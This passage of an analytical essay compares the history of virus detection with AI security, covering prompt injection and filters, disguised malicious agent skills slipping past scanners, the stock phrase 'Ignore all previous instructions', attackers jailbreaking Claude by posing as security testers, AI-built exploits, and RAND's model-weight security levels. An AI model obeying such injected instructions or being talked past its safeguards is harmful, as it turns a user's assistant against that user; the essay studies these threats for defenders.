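Fred Cohen, who formally defined the computer virus as a graduate student in the early 1980s, showed that no virus scanner can be perfect. Suppose a detector could examine any program and always finish with the correct answer, "virus" or "clean". In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) imagines a program that runs this detector on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. The program infects nothing if the answer is "virus" and infects other programs if the answer is "clean", so the detector is wrong either way.

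Detecting viruses by their behaviour runs into the same problem. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, a tool that turns source code into a working program. A compiler that builds a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, though nobody would want to block it. Whether a compiler does this depends on the source code it receives, so a perfect monitor would have to judge that code in advance, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

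Cohen's proof shows that every detector fails on some program, but it leaves open whether each virus could have its own perfect detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, which IBM researchers Dave Chess and Steve White presented at a conference in 2000, rules this out. It describes a single virus that no program can detect without error, even if analysts have a copy and understand it completely.

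The virus contains a small test and spreads only if the test comes out negative. Each time it spreads, it replaces the test in the new copy with a random program. For any detector, one possible copy therefore contains that detector as its test. This copy runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts, like Cohen's program.

Both results apply only to a detector that must be right about every possible program, so an imperfect detector can still be useful. A real scanner could flag every program built like Chess and White's virus. It would sometimes flag a copy that never spreads, but the paper points out that no user would object. A scanner that flagged every program would miss no viruses, but nobody would use it. The proofs show that no scanner can eliminate both misses and false alarms, but they don't establish how many of each a good scanner makes on the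 programs people actually use.

Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and some false negatives to catch a large number of viruses. White (1998) reported in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research* that technology for known viruses had been "very successful", while the automatic handling of unknown ones was still being developed. Chess and White's paper concludes from Cohen's proof that buyers can dismiss any product that claims to detect all possible viruses.

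### Why most alarms can be false

How much a scanner's errors matter depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner detects 99 per cent of the malicious files and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

The scanner finds 99 of the 100 malicious files. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless files, or about 1,000. Only 9 per cent of the roughly 1,100 alarms are therefore real, and an analyst who checks them may soon stop looking carefully.

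A scanner that found all 100 malicious files would hardly change this, since only 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help much more, because about half the alarms would then be real. The easiest way to do this is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the scanner will then miss more malicious files.

A second check can reduce false alarms without such a large loss. If it removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 99 per cent of the real ones, about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because scanners that look for the same features tend to make the same mistakes. Symantec's second check, for example, tried to decrypt the suspicious file.

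The same scanner would appear very accurate in a test where half the files were malicious, because nearly all its alarms would be real. Companies that filter prompts face a harder case. Swanda and colleagues say attacks are such a small part of normal traffic that detectors have to run at very low false-alarm rates, which makes them less accurate.

### What else reduced infections

Antivirus scanners look for attacks, while patches remove the vulnerabilities that attacks exploit. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than a month earlier. Many owners had not installed the patch. Automatic updates shorten the time that computers stay vulnerable without relying on each owner to act, but they can also deliver a malicious release, as the attacks on software packages showed.

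Signing software makes it harder for attackers to pass off a virus as an official update, but a signature does not show that a program is safe. Signing works better when a company also reviews programs before distributing them and can block a publisher who turns out to be malicious, as phone makers do in their app stores.

Isolation limits what a program can reach. A program on an older PC could usually read and change all the user's files, while a phone app normally has its own storage and needs permission to use the camera or contacts. Willison doubts the suggestion in Stuckey's comparison that ordinary users learned to avoid viruses. He thinks phones have done much better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

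Documents became safer in a similar way. By 1997 virus writers were using macros, small programs inside documents, so opening a letter or spreadsheet could spread a virus. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. Users could still read the text, and the scanner no longer had to detect every malicious macro.

Programming languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of the memory errors that older languages such as C allow. Hacktron used an error of this kind to take over OpenAI's forum with a picture. Williams-King and colleagues say that such errors make up about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities, and that decades of attempts to protect programs written in C had little success. However, rewriting old software is expensive, and a safe language does not stop a user from installing malware or an administrator from misconfiguring a login.

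It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because companies introduced them over the same years. Attackers also changed their methods, and many now trick employees or steal credentials, which a virus scanner cannot prevent.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Skills, the packages of instructions and sample code for coding agents, come closest to repeating the history of viruses. Several companies and volunteers have written scanners that check a skill before anyone installs it. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 malicious skills without changing how they behaved. Their most thorough disguise, which works like the encryption in older viruses, got more than 90 per cent of the skills past each of eight scanners.

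The researchers also ran suspect skills in a sandbox and tracked what happened to sensitive data. This method caught 97 per cent of the malicious skills in one test, with false alarms on 2 per cent of harmless ones. In another test, on real-world malicious skills, it caught 87 per cent and did about as well when they were disguised. The detection rate of the best scanner that only read the files fell from 99 to 10 per cent when the researchers used a lighter disguise. The scan that caught about 90 per cent of Qu and colleagues' poisoned skills could therefore do much worse once attackers adapt to it.

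Even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large marketplace. If 300 of 40,000 skills were malicious, the sandbox would flag about 291 of them along with 794 harmless ones, so only 27 per cent of the alarms would be real. That may still be manageable, since people could review 1,085 skills more easily than 40,000. Attackers could also design malicious skills to behave harmlessly in a sandbox, as they do with other malware.

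Known attacks on language models are easier to block too. Cisco's system collects new reports of attacks every night. When an attack has a recognisable pattern, an analyst writes a signature for it using YARA, a tool originally made to identify malware, and tests it on ordinary prompts before release. This protects customers while the company retrains its learned detector, which takes longer. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that such rules are fast and precise against attacks with familiar wording but miss attacks reworded with synonyms.

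Some known attacks worked for a long time. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. A filter could easily have caught that exact phrase, though attackers would soon have found another.

In both fields, attackers benefit from being able to test defences in private. The program in Cohen's proof contains a copy of the detector, but a virus writer needs only to buy the scanner and change the virus until the scanner stops detecting it. Ji and colleagues could read the rules of all the scanners they tested because the code was public. An attacker can also download a public prompt filter and test any number of texts on it without its owner knowing.

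An attacker has less freedom with a filter that runs only on an AI company's servers, where the company can record every attempt. Willison, who is otherwise sceptical of such defences, sees this as a real advantage for OpenAI. The company can look for new attacks across all its users and block them centrally, so each successful method should work for only a short time. Early antivirus companies had to wait for someone to send them a sample and then for customers to install the new signatures.

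### Where it fails

A polymorphic virus could change its appearance in countless ways, but it always had to turn back into the same code before it ran, so scanners could eventually detect it. A prompt injection has no common underlying form to detect, because an attacker can write the same request as an order, a polite reminder or an office notice, and the model can follow any version directly.

The same sentence can also be harmless or malicious depending on who wrote it. "Send the signed contract to this address" is a normal request from a lawyer but an attack in an email from a stranger. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two, which helps explain the false alarms that Nasr and colleagues expected from stricter filters.

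The action the attacker wants stays the same across these versions. Software can check whether a contract is about to leave the company, however the request was worded, just as Ji and colleagues watched what skills did. Such a check does not help against a jailbreak that produces only text.

Attackers also need less skill. In 1997 a virus writer might spend months on a disguise that an analyst could defeat in an afternoon. Williams-King and colleagues argued in January 2025 that language models take less effort to attack than to defend, because anyone can write a new prompt, while defences take a lot of work and protect poorly against attacks they weren't built for. Jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes much more work than it did then.

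AI developers also have a new advantage as defenders, because they can retrain the model under attack, whereas antivirus companies could not rewrite Windows or the programs their customers used. A developer can also replace a model on its own servers for all users at once, so nobody stays exposed because they failed to install an update. This does not work for open-weight models, since people can keep using the old version.

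Writers disagree about how much retraining can achieve. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff, who organised a large public prompt injection competition, rejects the comparison with ordinary security: "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He says a programmer who fixes a bug in ordinary code can be almost certain that it is gone, but a developer who trains a model against an attack can be almost certain that the problem remains. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes Schneier and his co-author Raghavan as saying that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

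Schulhoff is right that retraining gives no guarantee, but he understates what it can do. Anthropic's newer models resist far more attacks than its older ones. He sells courses and testing services in AI security, so he stands to gain if people believe ordinary security staff cannot handle the problem. Swanda and colleagues have the opposite interest, because their employer sells filters. They compare these filters with malware protection, which cannot guarantee safety but reduces risk through several layers and quick responses. Both sides accept that new attacks will get through.

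Attackers can also manipulate the product itself. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. A worker would refuse, but a language model may comply. Antivirus software protects a computer from a hostile program, whereas in prompt injection the attacker gets the user's own assistant to misuse its permissions. Filters can fail in the same way, and the NCSC warns that no add-on product can completely remove the risk.

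In December 2025 OpenAI instead described prompt injection as "much like scams and social engineering on the web" (Fortune, 2025). This comparison is better in some ways, since scams also use ordinary language and depend on deceiving someone. But one of Schulhoff's readers pointed out that a person may become suspicious after three attempts, while a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the first two, so the company running it would have to notice the pattern.

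Schulhoff and the people who like the virus comparison give similar practical advice. He recommends running code in a sandbox and restricting access to data. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (mbgsec, 2025), a security researcher's commentary, strongly agrees with Stuckey's comparison and calls for hard boundaries, such as requiring a person to take part whenever an agent uses certain sites. These are forms of isolation, which probably did more to protect phones than teaching people to recognise viruses.

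Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy. His reason, which also applies to prompt injection, was that a computer has no fundamental way to tell information meant as data from information meant as a program. But he considered complete isolation unacceptable for people who wanted to benefit from each other's work. Phone makers could separate apps with little loss of usefulness because a game rarely needs to read the user's email. An AI assistant is useful largely because it can read the email, open the calendar and send the file, so isolating it removes more of its usefulness.

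## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Isolation limits what an attacker can do with a flaw, but removing the flaw before anyone exploits it is better. AI models can now find vulnerabilities in ordinary software and write both exploits and patches for them. Attackers and defenders can use much the same models. Which side gains more depends on how many flaws each finds and how quickly defenders patch every affected machine.

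### One bug against ten thousand

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, uses a short calculation to explain why attack was easier than defence. It supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs and that a tester needs a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has the source code, a large staff and outside laboratories, which together give him 10 million hours a year.

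With a million bugs to find, a thousand hours of testing turns up one on average. Paddy therefore finds one bug in a year, while Brian finds 10,000. But 10,000 is only 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that Brian has missed Paddy's bug. (Anderson's paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, which does not follow from the paper's own assumptions.)

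Anderson accepted that perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security. Paddy would then need a hundred helpers, but their combined effort would still be far less than Brian's. A defender could overcome this disadvantage by removing a whole class of bugs with one change, or by making the critical part of a system small enough to check completely.

His result depends on Brian finding such a small share of the bugs. Call that share *f*. If the two sides search independently, a bug that the attacker finds has a probability of 1 − *f* of surviving the defender's search. An attacker who finds *k* bugs has at least one that still works with probability 1 − *f*ᵏ:

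| Share of bugs the defender finds and fixes | Attacker finds 1 bug | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Even if a defender does the enormous amount of work needed to go from finding 1 per cent of the bugs to finding 75 per cent, an attacker who has found ten will still usually get in. AI also lets the attacker search faster and find more bugs, so it helps the defender decisively only if it finds nearly all of them.

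The table is too pessimistic if both sides tend to find the same bugs, because the defender's repairs then remove more of the bugs the attacker knows about. There are signs that this happens with AI. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. However, this overlap helps the defender only after the bug is repaired. Someone else will probably find the same bug soon, so OpenSSH now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

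### What happens as both sides search harder

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much each side has to invest to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to computer security in 2019. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their result: when both sides invest little, further investment tends to help the attacker, and when both already invest a lot, it tends to help the defender.

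Anderson's model produces the same pattern. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and each side independently finds the same share of them. If each finds 10 per cent, the attacker finds 100 bugs, and the defender misses 90 of them. At 50 per cent, the attacker finds 250 that the defender misses. At 90 per cent that number falls to 90, and at 99 per cent to about 10. If AI makes bugs easier for everyone to find, software could become more dangerous before it becomes safer.

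Not every technology follows this pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies and thought that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that the part of the result that favours defenders depends on companies investing in defence. If attackers use AI and a company does nothing, the company is worse off, even if good defensive tools are available.

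Chauvin, who earlier studied the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar argument about current models in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. He argues that until recently, so few people were looking for flaws in so much code that attackers and defenders seldom found the same ones. Fuzzing, an older kind of automation, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. But people have to set it up separately for each piece of code, so a lot of important software was never thoroughly tested. An AI model can simply read the code, which makes it possible for the first time to search most of it.

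Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it examined. He thinks serious flaws are often easy to see once someone reads the right lines, and nobody had read most of these projects with security in mind. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. Developers can also check new code before release, so fewer flaws reach users.

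By the arithmetic above, 75 per cent is not enough. The remaining quarter may be harder to find, which would help defenders, but Chauvin offers his figure only as a best guess. He also worries about a few exceptions, such as flaws that depend on the exact timing of events. He expects defenders to win the search for vulnerabilities in the long run, after a dangerous period in 2026 and 2027. During that period, each patch for an old flaw shows attackers where the flaw is, and anyone who has not installed the patch becomes an easier target.

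Chauvin is less hopeful about the later stages of an attack. A model that writes exploits helps defenders prove that a reported flaw is real, but otherwise it mainly helps attackers. A model that can carry out a whole intrusion makes it worthwhile to attack small organisations that criminals used to ignore because a person's time cost more than the likely profit. He thinks this problem could last long after easy zero-days have run out.

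*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage is not very useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for choosing what research to fund, but a developer deciding whether to release a model that finds vulnerabilities still needs to estimate who will use it first and to what effect.

### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

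Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners, which build or maintain important software, received access to Mythos Preview before the public could use any model like it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

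While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. The numbers come from Anthropic, which stands to benefit from them, but anyone can inspect the product Mozilla fixed.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and it rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4 per cent. One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

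Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had told them about. A typical serious flaw took two weeks to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November the backlog had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public list on 8 September and 2 November. The number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. Duplicates, meaning flaws someone else had also reported, rose from 2 to more than 1,600.

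VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure", which is too harsh if it refers to the model's ability to find flaws. Many of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. VulnCheck's own research also shows that the list misses repairs. It traced 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the list marks as fixed. But even if the true number of repairs were several times higher, far more flaws would have been found than fixed.

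VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442. That is 0.45 per cent, compared with Google's figure of 0.23 per cent for all vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic's findings are more attractive to attackers than other vulnerabilities, but they give no reason to think the findings are less attractive.

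Maintainers do not always agree that a reported flaw is a vulnerability. In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to open-source projects that sign up for it and leaves more of the checking to them. One of these projects was curl, a data-transfer program that much other software includes. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, and they had yet to assess the other nine.

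This is far below the success rate that Anthropic gives for its checked findings. Part of the difference may be that some real bugs are of no use to an attacker. Curl is also only one project, and an unusually well-inspected one, so it probably had fewer serious flaws left to find. But its maintainers still had to read all 25 reports, and spending several evenings to find six minor flaws may not be a good use of a volunteer's time.

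Companies that own the code and pay people to fix it have done better. Customers of another Anthropic service, which searches a company's own programs and proposes repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the service's first three weeks. Microsoft fixed about 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025. It fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, and Hackaday reports that the company credits AI for the increase. If Chauvin is right that old flaws will run out, these monthly totals should eventually fall permanently, but one lower month is not enough to show that the decline has begun.

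### What attackers have done with AI so far

UK AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack with many steps. Anthropic reports AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges from beginning to end. This supports Chauvin's worry about whole intrusions, although a real security team might still detect a model that succeeds in a simulation.

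In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was a Python script that bypassed the second login step in a popular browser-based tool for managing servers. The group planned to attack many organisations at once. The criminals had used AI to find a flaw that defenders had missed, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in their work had probably spoiled the attempt, and that the tool's maker released a patch after Google told it about the flaw.

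By November Google had seen attackers go further. Its analysts found a system called exploit_agent, connected to several AI models, on a server that the owner had left exposed. The system compares a web application's code before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch removes, then writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement. The same server held data stolen from victims. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that other attackers use free AI tools made for penetration testers. For now these tools are fast, but they leave traces that make them easier to detect.

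Google's statistics also suggest that AI has helped attackers more with known flaws than with new ones. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting an average of about 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025, 8 of them zero-days, and 18 a month from January to August 2026, 11 of them zero-days. Exploitation of flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, while zero-days rose by less than half. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, though its counts don't measure how many of these attackers used AI.

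A security executive quoted by ITPro sees two possible reasons why zero-days have risen only slightly. Models may not yet be good at finding important new flaws, or, less likely in his view, states and brokers may be finding them and keeping them secret. The first explanation has become harder to believe since OpenAI's agents found at least three zero-days in the company's package store within a few weeks. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, although a single campaign can distort one month's figure.

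Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. Over 1,500 of these flaws were in AI-related software, such as model servers and tools for building agents, but Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of them. One was a flaw in LiteLLM that let attackers take over the server and steal keys to AI services.

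Chauvin expects the gap between the number of flaws disclosed and the number exploited to shrink. In 2025 researchers rated about 4,000 new vulnerabilities as critical, while CISA added only about 240 to its catalogue of exploited ones. He thinks attackers ignored most of the others because they lacked the time to write exploits, which AI can now write for them. But many AI-written exploits don't work. Hundreds of useless ones appeared online after PHP, a language that many websites run on, received patches for two flaws in October. Defenders still had to take the time to check each one.

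### From a published patch to an installed one

An attacker who learns about a flaw from its patch can exploit that flaw only on systems that have not yet installed the patch. For these attacks, the time systems remain unpatched matters more than the number of flaws either side discovers.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. Google's figure for the average time from patch to first exploitation was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2024, exploitation began an average of one day before the patch, and Kutscher's estimate for 2025 is seven days before. Most of that change happened before models could write good exploits, so AI cannot be the main cause. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that the security company Rapid7 found this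 percentage for the third quarter of 2026.

Organisations are still slow to patch even the vulnerabilities they have most reason to fix quickly. The credit-rating company Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

The studies cover different organisations, so subtracting one figure from another gives only a rough estimate of how long systems are exposed. A system patched on day 87 is exposed for 24 days if attacks start on day 63, and for 80 days if they start on day 7. If AI lets attackers start on day 1, the exposure grows only to 86 days, whereas halving the time to patch would cut it from 80 days to about 36. An owner this slow therefore has much more to gain from speeding up than attackers do.

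An AI agent built by Hacktron, the firm that broke into OpenAI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which help-desk staff use to control other people's computers. The flaw let someone without a login run commands on the product. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its becoming public, and five more groups were within seven. They gave themselves higher privileges, copied data, and installed remote-control programs and cryptocurrency-mining software.

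A customer who installed the repair in the first three days would have avoided all the attacks in Google's timeline. One who took 87 days would have been exposed for at least 83 days. The agent's discovery made the first customer safer, since the flaw would otherwise have stayed in the software. But it put the second in more danger, at least for those months, because without it these attackers might not have known about the flaw.

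Attackers can move just as quickly when an attack requires combining several flaws. In August 2026 researchers used AI to build working exploits for a pair of flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program, within a day. Four days later an attacker, who had probably also used AI, launched exploits against hundreds of organisations, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), which cites Google's findings.

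Patches can be hard to install quickly even when the software's makers release them immediately. In November, news leaked of a memory error in Java, which runs a large share of the world's business software. The firm that had found the error went public early, and the makers released fixes the same afternoon. But an organisation may have dozens of copies of Java, including one inside each of its containers, and Hackaday notes that the usual scanners for outdated components do not find them. The flaw affects only certain newer processors and is hard to exploit, which gives administrators some time to install the fixes.

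Some equipment never gets patched because its maker has gone out of business or never provided a way to update it. Updates can also break things. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Administrators therefore have reason to test patches before installing them everywhere, and AI has given them many more to test.

AI can shorten this stage as well. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This makes sense when attackers are already exploiting a flaw and a customer can restart the affected machines without much disruption. Waiting is safer for most other flaws, since few will ever lead to an attack.

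With so many patches, the order in which a company installs them matters. Roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities had been numbered in 2026 by mid-November, but only around 200 of them were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A company that cannot install every patch can start with those and with any system exposed to the internet. When CISA added a login flaw in some versions of OpenSSH on 9 November, it gave federal agencies three days to fix it. But the catalogue only includes flaws that someone has noticed attackers using. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a zero-day in vCenter, which companies use to manage virtual machines, for more than two months before its maker released a fix.

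On this evidence, AI in 2026 helps organisations that control their own code and update it within days, because they remove more flaws than before and leave attackers little time to use them. It harms those that patch slowly, depend on overworked volunteers or run equipment that nobody updates. Large AI developers can benefit when they write the software themselves but, as OpenAI's forum showed, may be harmed when they get it from others.

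### Who should have the most capable models?

AI companies can influence the balance between attackers and defenders by deciding who may use their models for security work, but both groups' requests to find a vulnerability look much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers, and lists as an open question how to steer the balance towards safety.

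Critics of restrictions say refusals mainly hinder honest people. A hospital's security team will usually accept a refusal, as Hugging Face's staff had to when they investigated the July break-in. A criminal can lie about his purpose, use a stolen key like those taken from OpenCode, or run an open-weight model with no filter. The operators of GTG-1002, for instance, got Claude's help by posing as security testers.

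An older version of this argument concerns publishing software flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's view that openness about software helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, gains little from publishing a map of its minefields. By this reasoning, wide access to AI bug-finders helps defenders who can act on the results. The unfixed findings from Glasswing suggest that many open-source projects cannot yet do so.

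Supporters of restrictions can reply that many attackers are not very skilled. The criminals with the AI-built zero-day made mistakes that a better model might have corrected. Anthropic argued in May that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that releasing one would make attacks much cheaper for almost anybody. Safeguards have improved since then. FAR.AI's testers found cheap universal jailbreaks for two leading models but none for two others, so refusals can at least keep out people with little money or patience.

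If Chauvin is right, finding vulnerabilities will eventually favour defenders, while writing exploits and breaking into live systems mostly favours attackers. A company could therefore let everyone search their own code and ask for fixes, but require proof of identity from anyone who wants a working exploit. But a working exploit is the quickest way to convince a maintainer that a report is serious, and without one, projects like curl may receive more reports that turn out not to matter.

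Vetted-access programmes try to make such exceptions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes some safeguards for security professionals such as penetration testers, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Glasswing is narrower, since it gives chosen organisations a model that others cannot use at all. In June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations to Glasswing's original 50 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

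Two hundred organisations can protect many more if they make widely used software. A fix to Firefox, for example, also protects people outside Glasswing. But these fixes don't repair a small company's own badly written web shop, and criminals with AI may soon find such companies worth attacking. Giving more people access to Mythos Preview would help these companies, though it would also create more accounts to steal or misuse. People got in through a contractor's access even when the list of users was still short.

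Restrictions on the best models also stop keeping their abilities from attackers once open-weight models, which are only some months behind, catch up. Until then, defenders with access can search for vulnerabilities using a tool that most attackers lack, so the value of the delay depends on how many they fix in that time.

Suppose defenders have a six-month head start. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in far less time than that, and browsers update themselves. But most of the findings in Glasswing's open-source projects were still unfixed after almost seven months. If maintainers release a patch after four months and a typical system takes another 87 days to get it, the patch arrives in the seventh month, after the head start is over. Paying people to check reports, write patches and help users install them would probably speed up these repairs, but giving more defenders access to the model would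 not speed them up much.

Attackers also don't need the best model to exploit a flaw that others have already found and patched. Exploit_agent used several models, including some run locally. Keeping the most capable models from criminals may prevent some zero-day attacks, but it does much less to protect a company that waits three months to install a published patch.

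## What would it take to stop a state or a rival from taking a frontier model?

A developer can decide who uses its best model only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta shared it with researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models seem to have leaked through people who had permission to hold the weights, without a break-in.

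The weights that criminals stole from Fireworks in October 2026 were probably from adapted open-weight models. No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known, but a spy who stole them would keep the theft secret.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, most of which have worked against real targets. The methods fall into nine categories and range from familiar ones, such as exploiting unpatched software, to bribery, extortion, wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover.

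The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those methods. The researchers used these judgements to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level would probably stop the matching class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

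| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Software updates, a second login step, permissions limited to each person's job |
| SL2 | A skilled professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Weights encrypted and kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Very few people with access, software for using the weights without copying them, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of defence |
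| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's resources | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

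SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. But SL2 leaves out insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3 the company has to decide who needs the weights themselves. Most researchers need to run or adjust the model, and a restricted program can let them do that without giving them the file. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have authorised access. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

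SL4 includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine would find only encrypted weights. Experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next big step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

Defences use several independent layers because a state will probably get past some of them. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of defeating each layer gets through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent and eight layers 0.4 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent for each layer, the attacker gets through all eight 43 per cent of the time. The layers must also be independent of each other, so three layers that one administrator's account can switch off count as a single layer.

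States also stockpile zero-days and other tools and reuse them, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing. A single price for an attack doesn't reflect this advantage. RAND assumes that the state is foreign and acts in secret. A developer would be much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

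In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, some measures would take years to put in place, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The main difficulty is that weights are safer in a sealed room, but a company has to keep its model online to sell it. RAND therefore recommended developing hardware that would hold the weights and let only the model's answers out.

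The experts disagreed most about what it would take to stop the most capable attackers. Their views ranged from believing the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone to believing no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because the most relevant attacks are secret.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

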